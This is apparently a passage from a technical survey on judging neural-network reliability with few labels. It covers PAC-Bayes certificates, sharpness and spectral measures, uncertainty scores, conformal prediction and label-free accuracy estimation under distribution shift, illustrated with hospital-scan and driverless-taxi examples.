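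They also tried several ways of dividing the data between the prior and the certificate and reported the best. Foong and colleagues, who did the same for illustration, note that a strictly valid bound would need a correction for this choice. The experiment shows that certificates beat small test sets, but leaves open whether they beat well-chosen ones.

### Certifying large models by learning very little

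With few cases, the divergence has to be tiny, so the model can learn only a few things from them. A large model that has already learned most of what it needs can get by with that. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, used this to certify large models from 100 labelled examples. They took several copies of a model, each already trained on a different task, and combined them by a weighted average:

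merged parameters = α₁ × parameters of copy 1 + … + αₖ × parameters of copy k

Only the weights α depend on the new data. The simplest version has one weight per copy, so merging seven copies of an image model with 88 million parameters requires learning only seven numbers. The prior gives every copy the same weight, and the divergence depends only on how far the seven weights move from those equal values.

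For the image model, they left out the copy trained on the target task and merged the others. Some of the results, with the best certificate in each row coming from different variants of the method, were:

| Task | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 11.7% | 30.9% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 34.0% | 54.1% |
| Textures (DTD) | 46.7% | 52.8% |

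They did the same with Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. On a task of judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, the merged model was wrong 20.0% of the time, and its certificate was 42.9%.

These guarantees hold for models that earlier methods could not certify from so few cases, but they fall far short of a safety claim. Kim and colleagues count any error limit below 100% as informative, yet the limit they certified on a yes-or-no task about following directions was 58.4%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing. Their main results also leave out three of the eight image tasks, because the merged models did not learn those tasks well enough to be worth certifying.

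Better merging would not lower the limits by much. Kim and colleagues also report a simpler form of the bound, in which the margin added to the training error was 20.5 percentage points for the original Mistral model, which had learned nothing from the 100 examples. The margin was almost the same for several merged models, so it comes mostly from having only 100 examples. With a few thousand examples, the certified margin was about five points or less on all five image tasks.

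Kim and colleagues also compared their certificates with the guarantee from training on half the cases and testing on the other half. The certificates were usually tighter. However, the test bound they describe is a Chernoff-type bound, not the exact binomial one. Foong and colleagues had also obtained tighter bounds than the Chernoff type with PAC-Bayes.

### A certificate for one fixed model

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) avoid the randomised model. They certify "judges", language models that decide whether another model's answer to a prompt is safe. They use a prior that gives higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. If a compressed file of b bits describes everything that training changed, the prior gives the model a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵇ, and the divergence for that single model is about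 0.69 × b. A divergence of 20 corresponds to about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text.

Developers often adapt a language model by training a small add-on and leaving the rest alone. The standard type of add-on, called LoRA, took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits even after compression, and its certificates were vacuous on all four datasets, including one with 300,567 cases. Lamb and colleagues shrank the add-on until, in one configuration, it needed only 80 bits. For a judge with one billion parameters, the tightest certificates at 95% confidence were:

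| Dataset | Training cases | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

With plenty of data, the certificate is within a few percentage points of the test error, but with 792 cases it is almost twice the test error. Choosing the add-on with the best certificate can also mean choosing a worse judge. On Egida, the add-on chosen this way had a test error of 20.4%, while choosing with a held-out set would have given one with 16.8%.

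Lamb and colleagues also varied the share of the data held out for an ordinary test-set bound. The PAC-Bayes bound was tighter when that share was very small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. But on the two smallest datasets, the ordinary bound became tighter once about 10% of the data was held out, which is only about 79 cases on Egida. The ordinary bound was again a Chernoff-type bound, so the exact binomial bound would probably have matched PAC-Bayes with fewer held-out cases.

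These studies don't support replacing a test set with a certificate whenever data are scarce. A certificate is most useful when developers can't spare even a few dozen cases for testing and the model needs only a small adjustment. The hospital might be in that position if a good network for similar scans already existed elsewhere. Even then, the certificate would apply only to patients like those in the training set. Foong and colleagues warn that assuming independent cases from one unchanging population is probably unrealistic in health care, and Lamb and colleagues require a new certificate after any change in the cases a judge will see.

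### Sharpness, norms and weight spectra

Researchers have also looked for properties of a trained network that predict, without guaranteeing, how well it generalises. Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. A network in a wide, flat region of low loss should need less precise parameters, which is the same intuition as the Occam factor in Bayesian evidence. Norms measure the overall size of the parameters. Weight spectra describe how the singular values of each layer's weight matrix are distributed. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches its input in a particular direction.

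Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of generalisation measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate. They stopped each network at the same training loss so that it could not explain differences in generalisation. They then checked whether each of more than 40 measures ranked the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Several measures related to sharpness did well, but many norms did badly, and some ranked the networks in roughly the reverse order.

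A measure can predict generalisation well on average and still fail in cases that matter to a developer. If it ranks networks correctly in 95% of comparisons when their width differs and in 35% when their learning rate differs, it averages 65% but would mislead anyone choosing a learning rate. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) made this objection in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They compared pairs of networks within many separate settings and looked at each measure's worst results as well as its average. None of the measures was reliable across all the settings.

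Later work has weakened the case for sharpness further. The simplest definitions of sharpness depend on how someone writes the network down, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had described in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). In many networks, multiplying one layer's parameters by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sharpness but leaves every prediction unchanged. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested modern image and language models using definitions that avoid this problem. Sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate more consistently than it tracked generalisation, and in several cases sharper networks did better on data from a different population.

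Weight spectra have the advantage of requiring neither training nor test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting Trends in the Quality of State-of-the-Art Neural Networks without Access to Training or Testing Data*, examined hundreds of published networks and found that measures of the spectra's shape could often separate better from worse networks within a family. But when Martin and Mahoney analysed networks from a competition on predicting generalisation, they found that these measures worked among networks of the same depth and could fail when depths were mixed, while measures of scale did the opposite.

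An assessor who receives only the finished taxi model could use such a measure to notice a badly trained layer, but could not tell from it alone how many pedestrians the model misses. To convert a spectrum or a sharpness value into an error rate, the assessor would need test results for similar models on similar streets, and would have to assume that the same relationship holds for the taxi model.

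### What aviation made of generalisation bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined whether generalisation bounds could help certify neural networks in aircraft. It worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for pilots, on *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) and a second report in 2021. The first report's main example was a network that finds the runway in camera images to guide a landing, and the second's was a network that spots other aircraft.

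The reports treat generalisation as a central part of learning assurance, their term for the evidence that a network's data and training give it the intended behaviour. Statistical learning theory helped make claims about generalisation precise, because a bound applies to a specified population, loss and confidence level. It was less useful for numerical estimates, because bounds based on the complexity of a deep network were generally too loose. Independent test data from a carefully defined operating domain therefore remained essential.

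EASA's later guidance on machine learning still asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds. On the evidence so far, an applicant with a reasonable number of independent test cases would be better off with a test bound than a PAC-Bayes certificate. With either method, the thousands of images a camera may record during one landing don't count as thousands of independent cases.

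## Measuring how uncertain a model is about each case

A test result or a certificate describes a classifier's errors over a whole population. Uncertainty quantification gives each scan its own uncertainty score, so the hospital can accept the classifier's answer for some patients and send the others to a doctor. The hospital can compute these scores without labels, but it needs labels to check whether they are any good.

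### Noise in the case and gaps in the training data

A classifier can be uncertain about a scan for two reasons. The patient may have moved, blurring the image so much that a doctor could not read it either. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. More training data would not remove it, though a second scan might. Or the scan may be sharp but show a disease that was absent from the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and training on scans of patients with that disease would reduce it.

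A network can learn about noise from its training data. If similar blurred scans came from both ill and healthy patients, it can learn to give such scans a probability near the observed share of ill patients. It can't learn in this way about a disease that is missing from the data. *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained on sedans and large buses. The classifier could have learned to separate them by length or by height, and both rules work perfectly on the training set. Given a limousine, the length rule confidently returns "bus" and the height rule "sedan". The training data can't be used to determine which is right, but a single network returns only one of the two answers.

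Estimates of a classifier's lack of knowledge are also hard to check. An assessor can find out whether a prediction was wrong, but there are no labels for how uncertain the classifier should have been. Developers would need many separate training sets to measure how much a prediction depends on which patients happened to be included, and the hospital has only one small set.

### Ensembles, dropout sampling and Laplace approximations

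The usual methods produce several predictions for the same scan and measure how much they disagree. A deep ensemble gets them from separately trained networks:

1. Train the same network five times on the same data, each time from different random starting parameters.
2. Run all five on the new scan to get five probabilities of disease.
3. Average them. The average is the ensemble's prediction.
4. Compute the entropy of the average, H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is the total uncertainty. It is zero when q is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when q is one half.
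5. Subtract the average entropy of the five separate predictions, which stands for noise. The remainder, called mutual information, measures disagreement and stands for lack of knowledge.

| Five probabilities of disease | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

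A blurred scan should produce the first row, and the second row is from the limousine example. The third row is typical of a healthy patient, but a patient with an unfamiliar disease would produce the same row if all five networks mistook the disease for healthy tissue.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it after training. For dropout sampling, they leave it on, run the same scan many times with different units switched off, and apply steps 3 to 5 to the results. A Laplace approximation instead draws several sets of parameters from a bell curve around the trained ones, the same curve that developers use to estimate Bayesian evidence. Limiting the curve to the network's last layer greatly reduces the computation needed.

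| Method | Training | Work for each new scan | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of k networks | k full runs | k full passes | k networks |
| Dropout sampling | One run | k full passes | One network |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | One run, then a curvature calculation | One full pass, with the last layer repeated k times | One network and a matrix for its last layer |

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five networks. A hospital can easily run that many. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, ran five networks on one graphics card in about 45 milliseconds per image, including the time to load and prepare the image.

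The amount of computation matters more for a taxi, which has to process images from several cameras continuously. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes repeated passes and multiple models as still computationally demanding on a vehicle's own hardware. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) reduces the computation by sharing most of one detection network among five groups of "object queries", the slots in which the network proposes objects.

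### Temperature scaling and calibration error

Neural networks are often overconfident, and temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A two-class network computes the log-odds of disease, z, and then converts them to a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Temperature scaling divides z by a number T before the conversion. If z = 4, the probability is 98.2% without scaling and 88.1% with T = 2. Developers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a calibration set.

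Since T is a single number, a small calibration set is enough to fit it. Adjusting T cannot change which of two answers is more probable, or which of two scans the network is more confident about. It therefore corrects the confidence figures without making the classifier more accurate or improving the choice of scans to send to a doctor.

To measure calibration, developers sort predictions into buckets by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bucket size:

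calibration error = Σ (cases in bucket / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

For 1,000 scans it might look like this:

| Confidence | Scans | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Below 80% | 100 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 percentage points.

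Filling in the "share right" column requires labels. A calibrated classifier and a badly overconfident one could give the same scans the same confidence figures, so the scans and figures alone are not enough to determine which classifier is calibrated.

A few labels are not enough to show whether a classifier is well calibrated. With 20 scans at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated classifier's accuracy would differ from its confidence by about 5 percentage points on average, by chance.

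### Conformal prediction with 99 calibration cases

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and chooses a threshold so that the set contains the right answer at a stated rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard version. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the steps are:

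1. Run the finished classifier on 99 labelled cases that played no part in its training.
2. Score each case as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that it was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. In general the rank is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

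If q is 0.8, every answer with a probability of at least 20% goes into the set. A scan that is 95% likely to be healthy gets the set {healthy}. One that is 70% likely to be healthy gets {healthy, diseased}, which is a reason to ask a doctor. When q is below 0.5, some scans get an empty set, and a doctor should see those too.

The method works because the new case is another draw from the same population. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set contains the right answer when the new score is among the 90 lowest, which has a 90% probability. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier will produce sets too large to be useful.

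The exact guarantee for n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α is

1 − α ≤ P(set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit again assumes no ties. The probability is an average over new cases and over draws of the calibration set, assuming all cases are drawn independently from one population.

Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer. The hospital will use only one calibration set, and its coverage depends on which cases happen to be in that set. Over many calibration sets of 99 cases, coverage follows the Beta(90, 10) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation here is about 3 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for 6%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos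 and Bates consider a calibration set of that size enough for most purposes.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each patient or subgroup. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B still have 90% coverage. For a rare disease, group B could be the patients who have it.

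The hospital can get a guarantee for ill patients by calibrating on them separately. If it uses 20 of its 60 diseased patients, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, and average coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%, but the actual coverage has a 7% chance of being below 80%. The rounding rule also matters with so few cases. A formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that with 60 calibration cases, using the ordinary 90% point of the scores, which is the 54th, gives an average coverage of only 88.5%.

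Conformal prediction needs held-out labels, but far fewer than certifying that a failure is rare. For a 99% coverage target, 99 diseased patients are enough, with the largest of their scores as the threshold, whereas a test to show a miss rate below 1% takes 299. Conformal prediction needs fewer because it guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that its own threshold covers at least 99% of diseased patients, it needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which again gives n = 299.

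The guarantee fails under distribution shift. Suppose a new scanner produces fainter images, and for 30% of ill patients the classifier gives the disease too low a probability to be included in the set. Coverage for ill patients is then 70%, but the threshold stays the same and the hospital gets no warning. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that coverage also may not follow the Beta distribution under shift or when cases depend on each other.

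The taxi company's video frames depend on each other in this way. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the method to detected objects in driving datasets, with targets of 99% for the object's type and 90% for the box around it. A taxi could treat the widened box as the space a pedestrian might occupy. The targets would apply to streets like those in the calibration set.

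### Referring the least certain cases

Suppose the hospital's classifier gets 400 of 10,000 scans wrong. The team ranks the scans by uncertainty and sends the least certain ones to a doctor. With a fairly good score, the results might be:

| Share of scans referred | Errors among referred scans | Errors left | Error rate on the remaining scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 140 | 260 | 2.7% |
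| 10% | 220 | 180 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 310 | 90 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 350 | 50 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 380 | 20 | 0.4% |

A useless score would leave the error rate at 4.0% in every row. Here the first 1,000 referrals remove 220 errors, but raising the referral rate from 30% to 50% removes only 30 more and gives doctors another 2,000 scans to read. The last 20 are confident errors, which the hospital could catch only by referring many more scans. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, plots the trade-off between errors and referrals as a curve and compares scores by the area under it, where lower is better.

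The team needs labelled cases to fill in such a table, and it needs a separate table for ill patients, since most of the 400 errors may be false alarms. Doctors will also get some of the referred scans wrong, because these tend to be the difficult ones.

When a driverless taxi's model is uncertain, the car can slow down, leave more room or stop. But unnecessary stops can be dangerous too. At ten camera frames a second, an uncertainty score that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 would cause a false alarm about every 17 minutes. The company would probably require several flagged frames in a row before the car brakes, which would slow its response to a real hazard.

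### What happens to the scores on unfamiliar data

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the median calibration error across the distorted versions, and the level that it exceeded in the worst quarter of them, both in percentage points:

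| Method | CIFAR10, median | CIFAR10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not usually mean good calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but quickly got worse as distortion was added. Ensembles did best on photographs, but not on data about online adverts, where the median error was 9.7 points for a single network, 10.0 for an ensemble and 11.3 with temperature scaling.

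Cases from classes absent from the training data were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 new classes. Ensembles did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

In *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics*, MacDonald, Foley and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in cancer. They trained four models to identify 32 cancer types from gene activity and tested them on samples from other sources. For types seen in training, accuracy fell from about 97% to 80–82%. Calibration error was 16 points for a single network and 5 for an ensemble.

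But the test data also included 40 samples of acral melanoma, a type absent from training that grows on the palms and soles and under the nails. All four models labelled every sample as cutaneous melanoma, and were more certain about them than about any other unseen type. MacDonald and colleagues consider such errors biologically reasonable because the cancers are related. But rare diseases often resemble common ones, so a hospital looking for a rare disease could miss it through the same kind of error.

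The thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues shows how a complete referral system can fail on a new dataset. They trained and tested five-network ensembles on 5,000 ultrasound images. The system recommended a biopsy, suggested that none was needed, or referred the image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed or the probability was intermediate. They then applied the same design, with all thresholds fixed in advance, to 614 images from another dataset. Calibration error rose from 1.4 to 19.0 points. The system responded to the change by referring 63% of images, up from 31%, but only 62% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules, down from 95%.

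Part of that drop occurred because malignant nodules made up 71% of the first dataset but only 38% of the second. If the system had handled each kind of nodule as well as before, the figure would still have fallen to about 83%. The rest of the drop, from 83% to 62%, reflects worse performance on the new images. The system never suggested "no biopsy" for a malignant nodule in the second dataset, but it made that suggestion for only six images.

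*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only 19 reported any measure of calibration. In those 19, the median calibration error was 8 points on internal tests and 17 when the test data differed from the training data, for instance because it came from another manufacturer's equipment. The best referral systems in the review had an error rate below 1% after referring 20% of images.

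An uncertainty score can rank cases the wrong way round. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several methods on tissue slides from clinics and scanners that were not in the training data. With one method, rejecting more of the slides it scored as most uncertain lowered accuracy on the rest. A hospital using that score to decide which cases to refer would have kept those the model was more likely to get wrong.

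Researchers in driving perception study the same methods in fog and other difficult conditions. *GroupEnsemble* compares ensembles and dropout sampling on street scenes with artificial fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) studies calibration under shift in networks that locate objects in three dimensions, with ensembles, dropout sampling and temperature scaling as baselines. *U-SEG* (2026), a large study of networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian, reaches the broadest conclusion. It found that dropout sampling and related methods gave useful scores under many conditions, but that anyone relying on them has to make sure the right conditions hold. A taxi company would have to check this on labelled scenes from its own streets.

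### Do the scores measure lack of knowledge?

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that common scores are bound to understate how much uncertainty comes from the model rather than from noise in the data. Their first reason is that when a network learns to predict a quantity along with its noise, the noise variance it learns is the real variance plus the square of its own systematic error. If a taxi's network places distant cyclists 3 metres too far away and the real noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the network will estimate a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 metres. If all five networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, their predictions will hardly differ, so the company would attribute the error to the sensor when it comes from the model.

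The second reason is that the networks in an ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects the random starting parameters, not how the predictions would change with a different training set. Jiménez and colleagues measured this in an artificial problem where they could generate unlimited training sets. They trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets and compared the spread of predictions with that of an ordinary ensemble of ten. The ensemble's spread was too small, as were the estimates from the other methods they tested, including ensembles that resample the training data.

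Other researchers accept many of these faults but draw a different conclusion. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) defends describing ignorance by a second-order measure, such as a distribution over possible predictions, and attributes the faults to the models that developers use to estimate it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) likewise criticises ensembles for the computation they need and their dependence on diversity among the networks, and calls for more expressive models. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) notes that there are few principled ways to check whether these distributions reflect real ignorance, and proposes a notion of "epistemic calibration" to address this. Conformal prediction avoids the dispute, but its sets do not clearly separate noise from lack of knowledge, as *probly* (2026) notes.

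A hospital deciding whom to refer doesn't need to know why the classifier is uncertain, because a blurred scan and an unfamiliar disease both call for a doctor. The thyroid results support this. On the original dataset, a simple score based on the ensemble's highest class probability ranked errors better than disagreement did, with an area under the error curve of 0.031 against 0.045 (lower is better). A single network scored 0.032, almost as good as the ensemble.

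This reply works for familiar kinds of case, where the team can measure how well a score ranks errors. It doesn't help with the acral melanomas, where total uncertainty was low too. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating scores for lack of knowledge as lower bounds, using several methods together, and checking separately for systematic error through held-out validation or expert knowledge. A hospital without spare labels would have to rely on its doctors, who could list the diseases missing from the training set and refer any patient whose symptoms suggest one of them, however confident the classifier is.

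## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled cases from the place of use

A hospital across town wants to use the classifier. It can send 10,000 recent scans tomorrow, but its doctors would need months to establish which patients had the disease. The taxi company has a similar problem after filming the streets of its second city for a few weeks. Both have plenty of cases from the right population but no correct answers for them. A label-free estimate of the model's accuracy in the new place combines these cases with labelled ones from the old hospital or city. Developers mainly use four methods, and each assumes that something has stayed the same between the two places.

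### Reweighting the old cases

If the new hospital sees more patients of a certain kind, the developers can give old patients of that kind more weight. Suppose the classifier labels a scan diseased whenever it shows a dark spot, and the old hospital has tested it on 1,000 patients:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Dark spot | 90 | 90 |
| No dark spot | 10 | 810 |

The classifier makes 90 false alarms and misses 10 patients, so its error rate is 10%. At the new hospital, 26% of scans show a spot, compared with 18% at the old one. The estimate is

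(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where the weight w(x) is the share of new cases that look like x divided by the share of old ones. Scans with a spot get a weight of 0.26/0.18 = 1.44, and the others get 0.74/0.82 = 0.90. The estimated error rate is (90 × 1.44 + 10 × 0.90)/1,000, or 13.9%.

This is correct if patients whose scans look alike are equally likely to be ill at both hospitals, and only the mix of scans differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift. But the new hospital may see more spots because more of its patients are ill, while the disease looks the same. This is called label shift. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) describes it as a reasonable assumption when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

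Under label shift, the developers work out the new share of ill patients, p. At the old hospital, 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones had a spot, so 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, which gives p = 20%. The classifier still misses 10% of ill patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones, so its error rate remains 10%.

The same scans therefore give an error rate of 13.9% if we assume covariate shift and 10% if we assume label shift. But the classifier misses a smaller share of ill patients under covariate shift (6.5%) than under label shift (10%).

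Reweighting also needs enough old cases of every kind that occurs in the new place. Suppose 20% of scenes in the taxi company's second city contain snow, but only 10 of the company's 100,000 labelled scenes do. Each of those ten scenes gets a weight of about 2,000, so one mistake among them raises the estimated error rate by two percentage points. If the company has no labelled snow scenes, reweighting cannot account for errors on snow.

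Because developers can't count how many real scans look alike, they can instead group scans by the classifier's confidence and compare the size of each group at the two hospitals. This assumes that, at each confidence level, the classifier is right equally often at both hospitals.

### Average and thresholded confidence

An even simpler estimate is the classifier's average confidence. If the average is 83% on the new scans, the developers predict that 83% of its answers are right. This needs no labels, but the classifier must be calibrated at the new hospital, and the developers can't check that without labels.

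Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which needs labelled validation cases from the old hospital:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on the old cases.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of old cases below it. With an error rate of 10%, this is the confidence that 10% of the cases fall short of.
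3. Count the share of new cases below that threshold, and take it as the new error rate.

The method assumes only that the number of cases below the threshold keeps matching the number of errors. Those cases need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

The table shows the results of both methods on 1,000 scans from each of four hospitals. The number of wrong answers at each hospital is in brackets, and in practice it would be unknown at the three new ones.

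| | Old hospital | More blurred scans | New scanner | Unfamiliar disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans at 95% confidence | 600 (30) | 400 (20) | 500 (40) | 600 (80) |
| Scans at 90% confidence | 300 (30) | 300 (30) | 300 (60) | 300 (30) |
| Scans at 60% confidence | 100 (40) | 300 (120) | 200 (100) | 100 (40) |
| True accuracy | 90% | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 83% | 86.5% | 90% |
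| Thresholded confidence | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

At the hospital with more blurred scans, the classifier is still calibrated, so average confidence estimates its accuracy exactly. Thresholded confidence gives an estimate 13 points too low because it counts every blurred scan as an error. With the new scanner, the classifier has become overconfident, so average confidence is 6.5 points too high, while thresholded confidence happens to be right. The last hospital has patients with a disease absent from the training data, and the classifier labels them healthy with high confidence. Its confidence figures are the same as at the old hospital, so both methods miss the drop in accuracy.

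Reweighting by confidence level would give the same answers here as average confidence, because the classifier was calibrated at the old hospital.

Garg and colleagues analysed a simple case in which thresholded confidence works. The classifier relies partly on a feature that always reveals the right answer and partly on one that is only correlated with it, such as a mark that one clinic's scanner prints on its scans. If only the strength of the mark's correlation with the disease changes, the method estimates accuracy correctly, but it overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range of values shrinks.

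### Disagreement between separately trained networks

Developers can also train the same network twice, with different random starting parameters, and count how often the two networks disagree on the new scans. If each is wrong on 5% of scans, they might disagree on between 0% and 10%, depending on how many errors they share. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. When both networks had trained on the same images, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

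They also proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all such networks is calibrated. To see why with two classes, suppose a share q of the networks labels a certain kind of scan diseased. Two networks picked at random disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these patients actually has the disease. A random network then raises a false alarm with probability q(1 − q) and misses the disease with probability (1 − q)q, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q). For q = 90%, both rates are 18%.

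The proof applies to the new hospital only if the ensemble is calibrated there. Jiang and colleagues used a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training networks on one style and testing them on another. When the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of styles. It did not match when networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

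Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. The gap between error and disagreement is no larger than a certain measure of the ensemble's calibration error, but measuring calibration error on new data requires the labels the method was meant to replace. It also isn't safe to assume that calibration carries over to new data, because they found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on data from the training population. The estimate is therefore least reliable when high disagreement suggests that something is wrong. They also show that the disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble predicts for itself, so the method has much the same weakness as average confidence. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about the circularity to the final version of their paper.

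Disagreement also misses errors that all the networks share, such as mistaking an unfamiliar disease for healthy tissue.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use disagreement differently. They don't assume that it equals the error rate, only that accuracy and agreement change in the same way between the two places:

1. Gather many networks. For most datasets they used at least 150.
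2. For pairs of networks, compute the share of cases on which the two agree, once on old cases and once on new ones.
3. Convert each share to its probit, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The probit of 95% is 1.645.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts new agreement from old agreement.
5. Apply the same line to the classifier's accuracy on old labelled cases.

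For a set of satellite images, the line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 95% accuracy on old images, the line gives 0.954 × 1.645 − 0.121 = 1.448, which converts back to 92.6%. Baek and colleagues also fitted a line to the true accuracies, and that line gives 92.0%.

The developers need no labels to check whether the pairs lie close to a line. In the experiments, when agreement followed a line, accuracy did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The estimate was then off by 2 points or less on average. Baek and colleagues observed this pattern but did not prove it, and the two lines matched only for neural networks. A hospital with one commercial classifier and no means of training others couldn't use the method.

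### Why every method needs an assumption

Two worlds could have the same old labelled scans, the same classifier and the same 10,000 new scans, but opposite diagnoses for every new patient. If the classifier labels 90% of the new scans correctly in one world, it labels only 10% correctly in the other. A label-free method uses the scans, the classifier and the old labels, which are identical in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate in both. That estimate must be at least 40 percentage points off in one of them.

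The argument holds even if only a small group of diagnoses could be reversed. If 5% of the new scans could show either healthy tissue or an unfamiliar disease that looks just like it, we can't determine the classifier's accuracy to within 5 percentage points from the scans alone.

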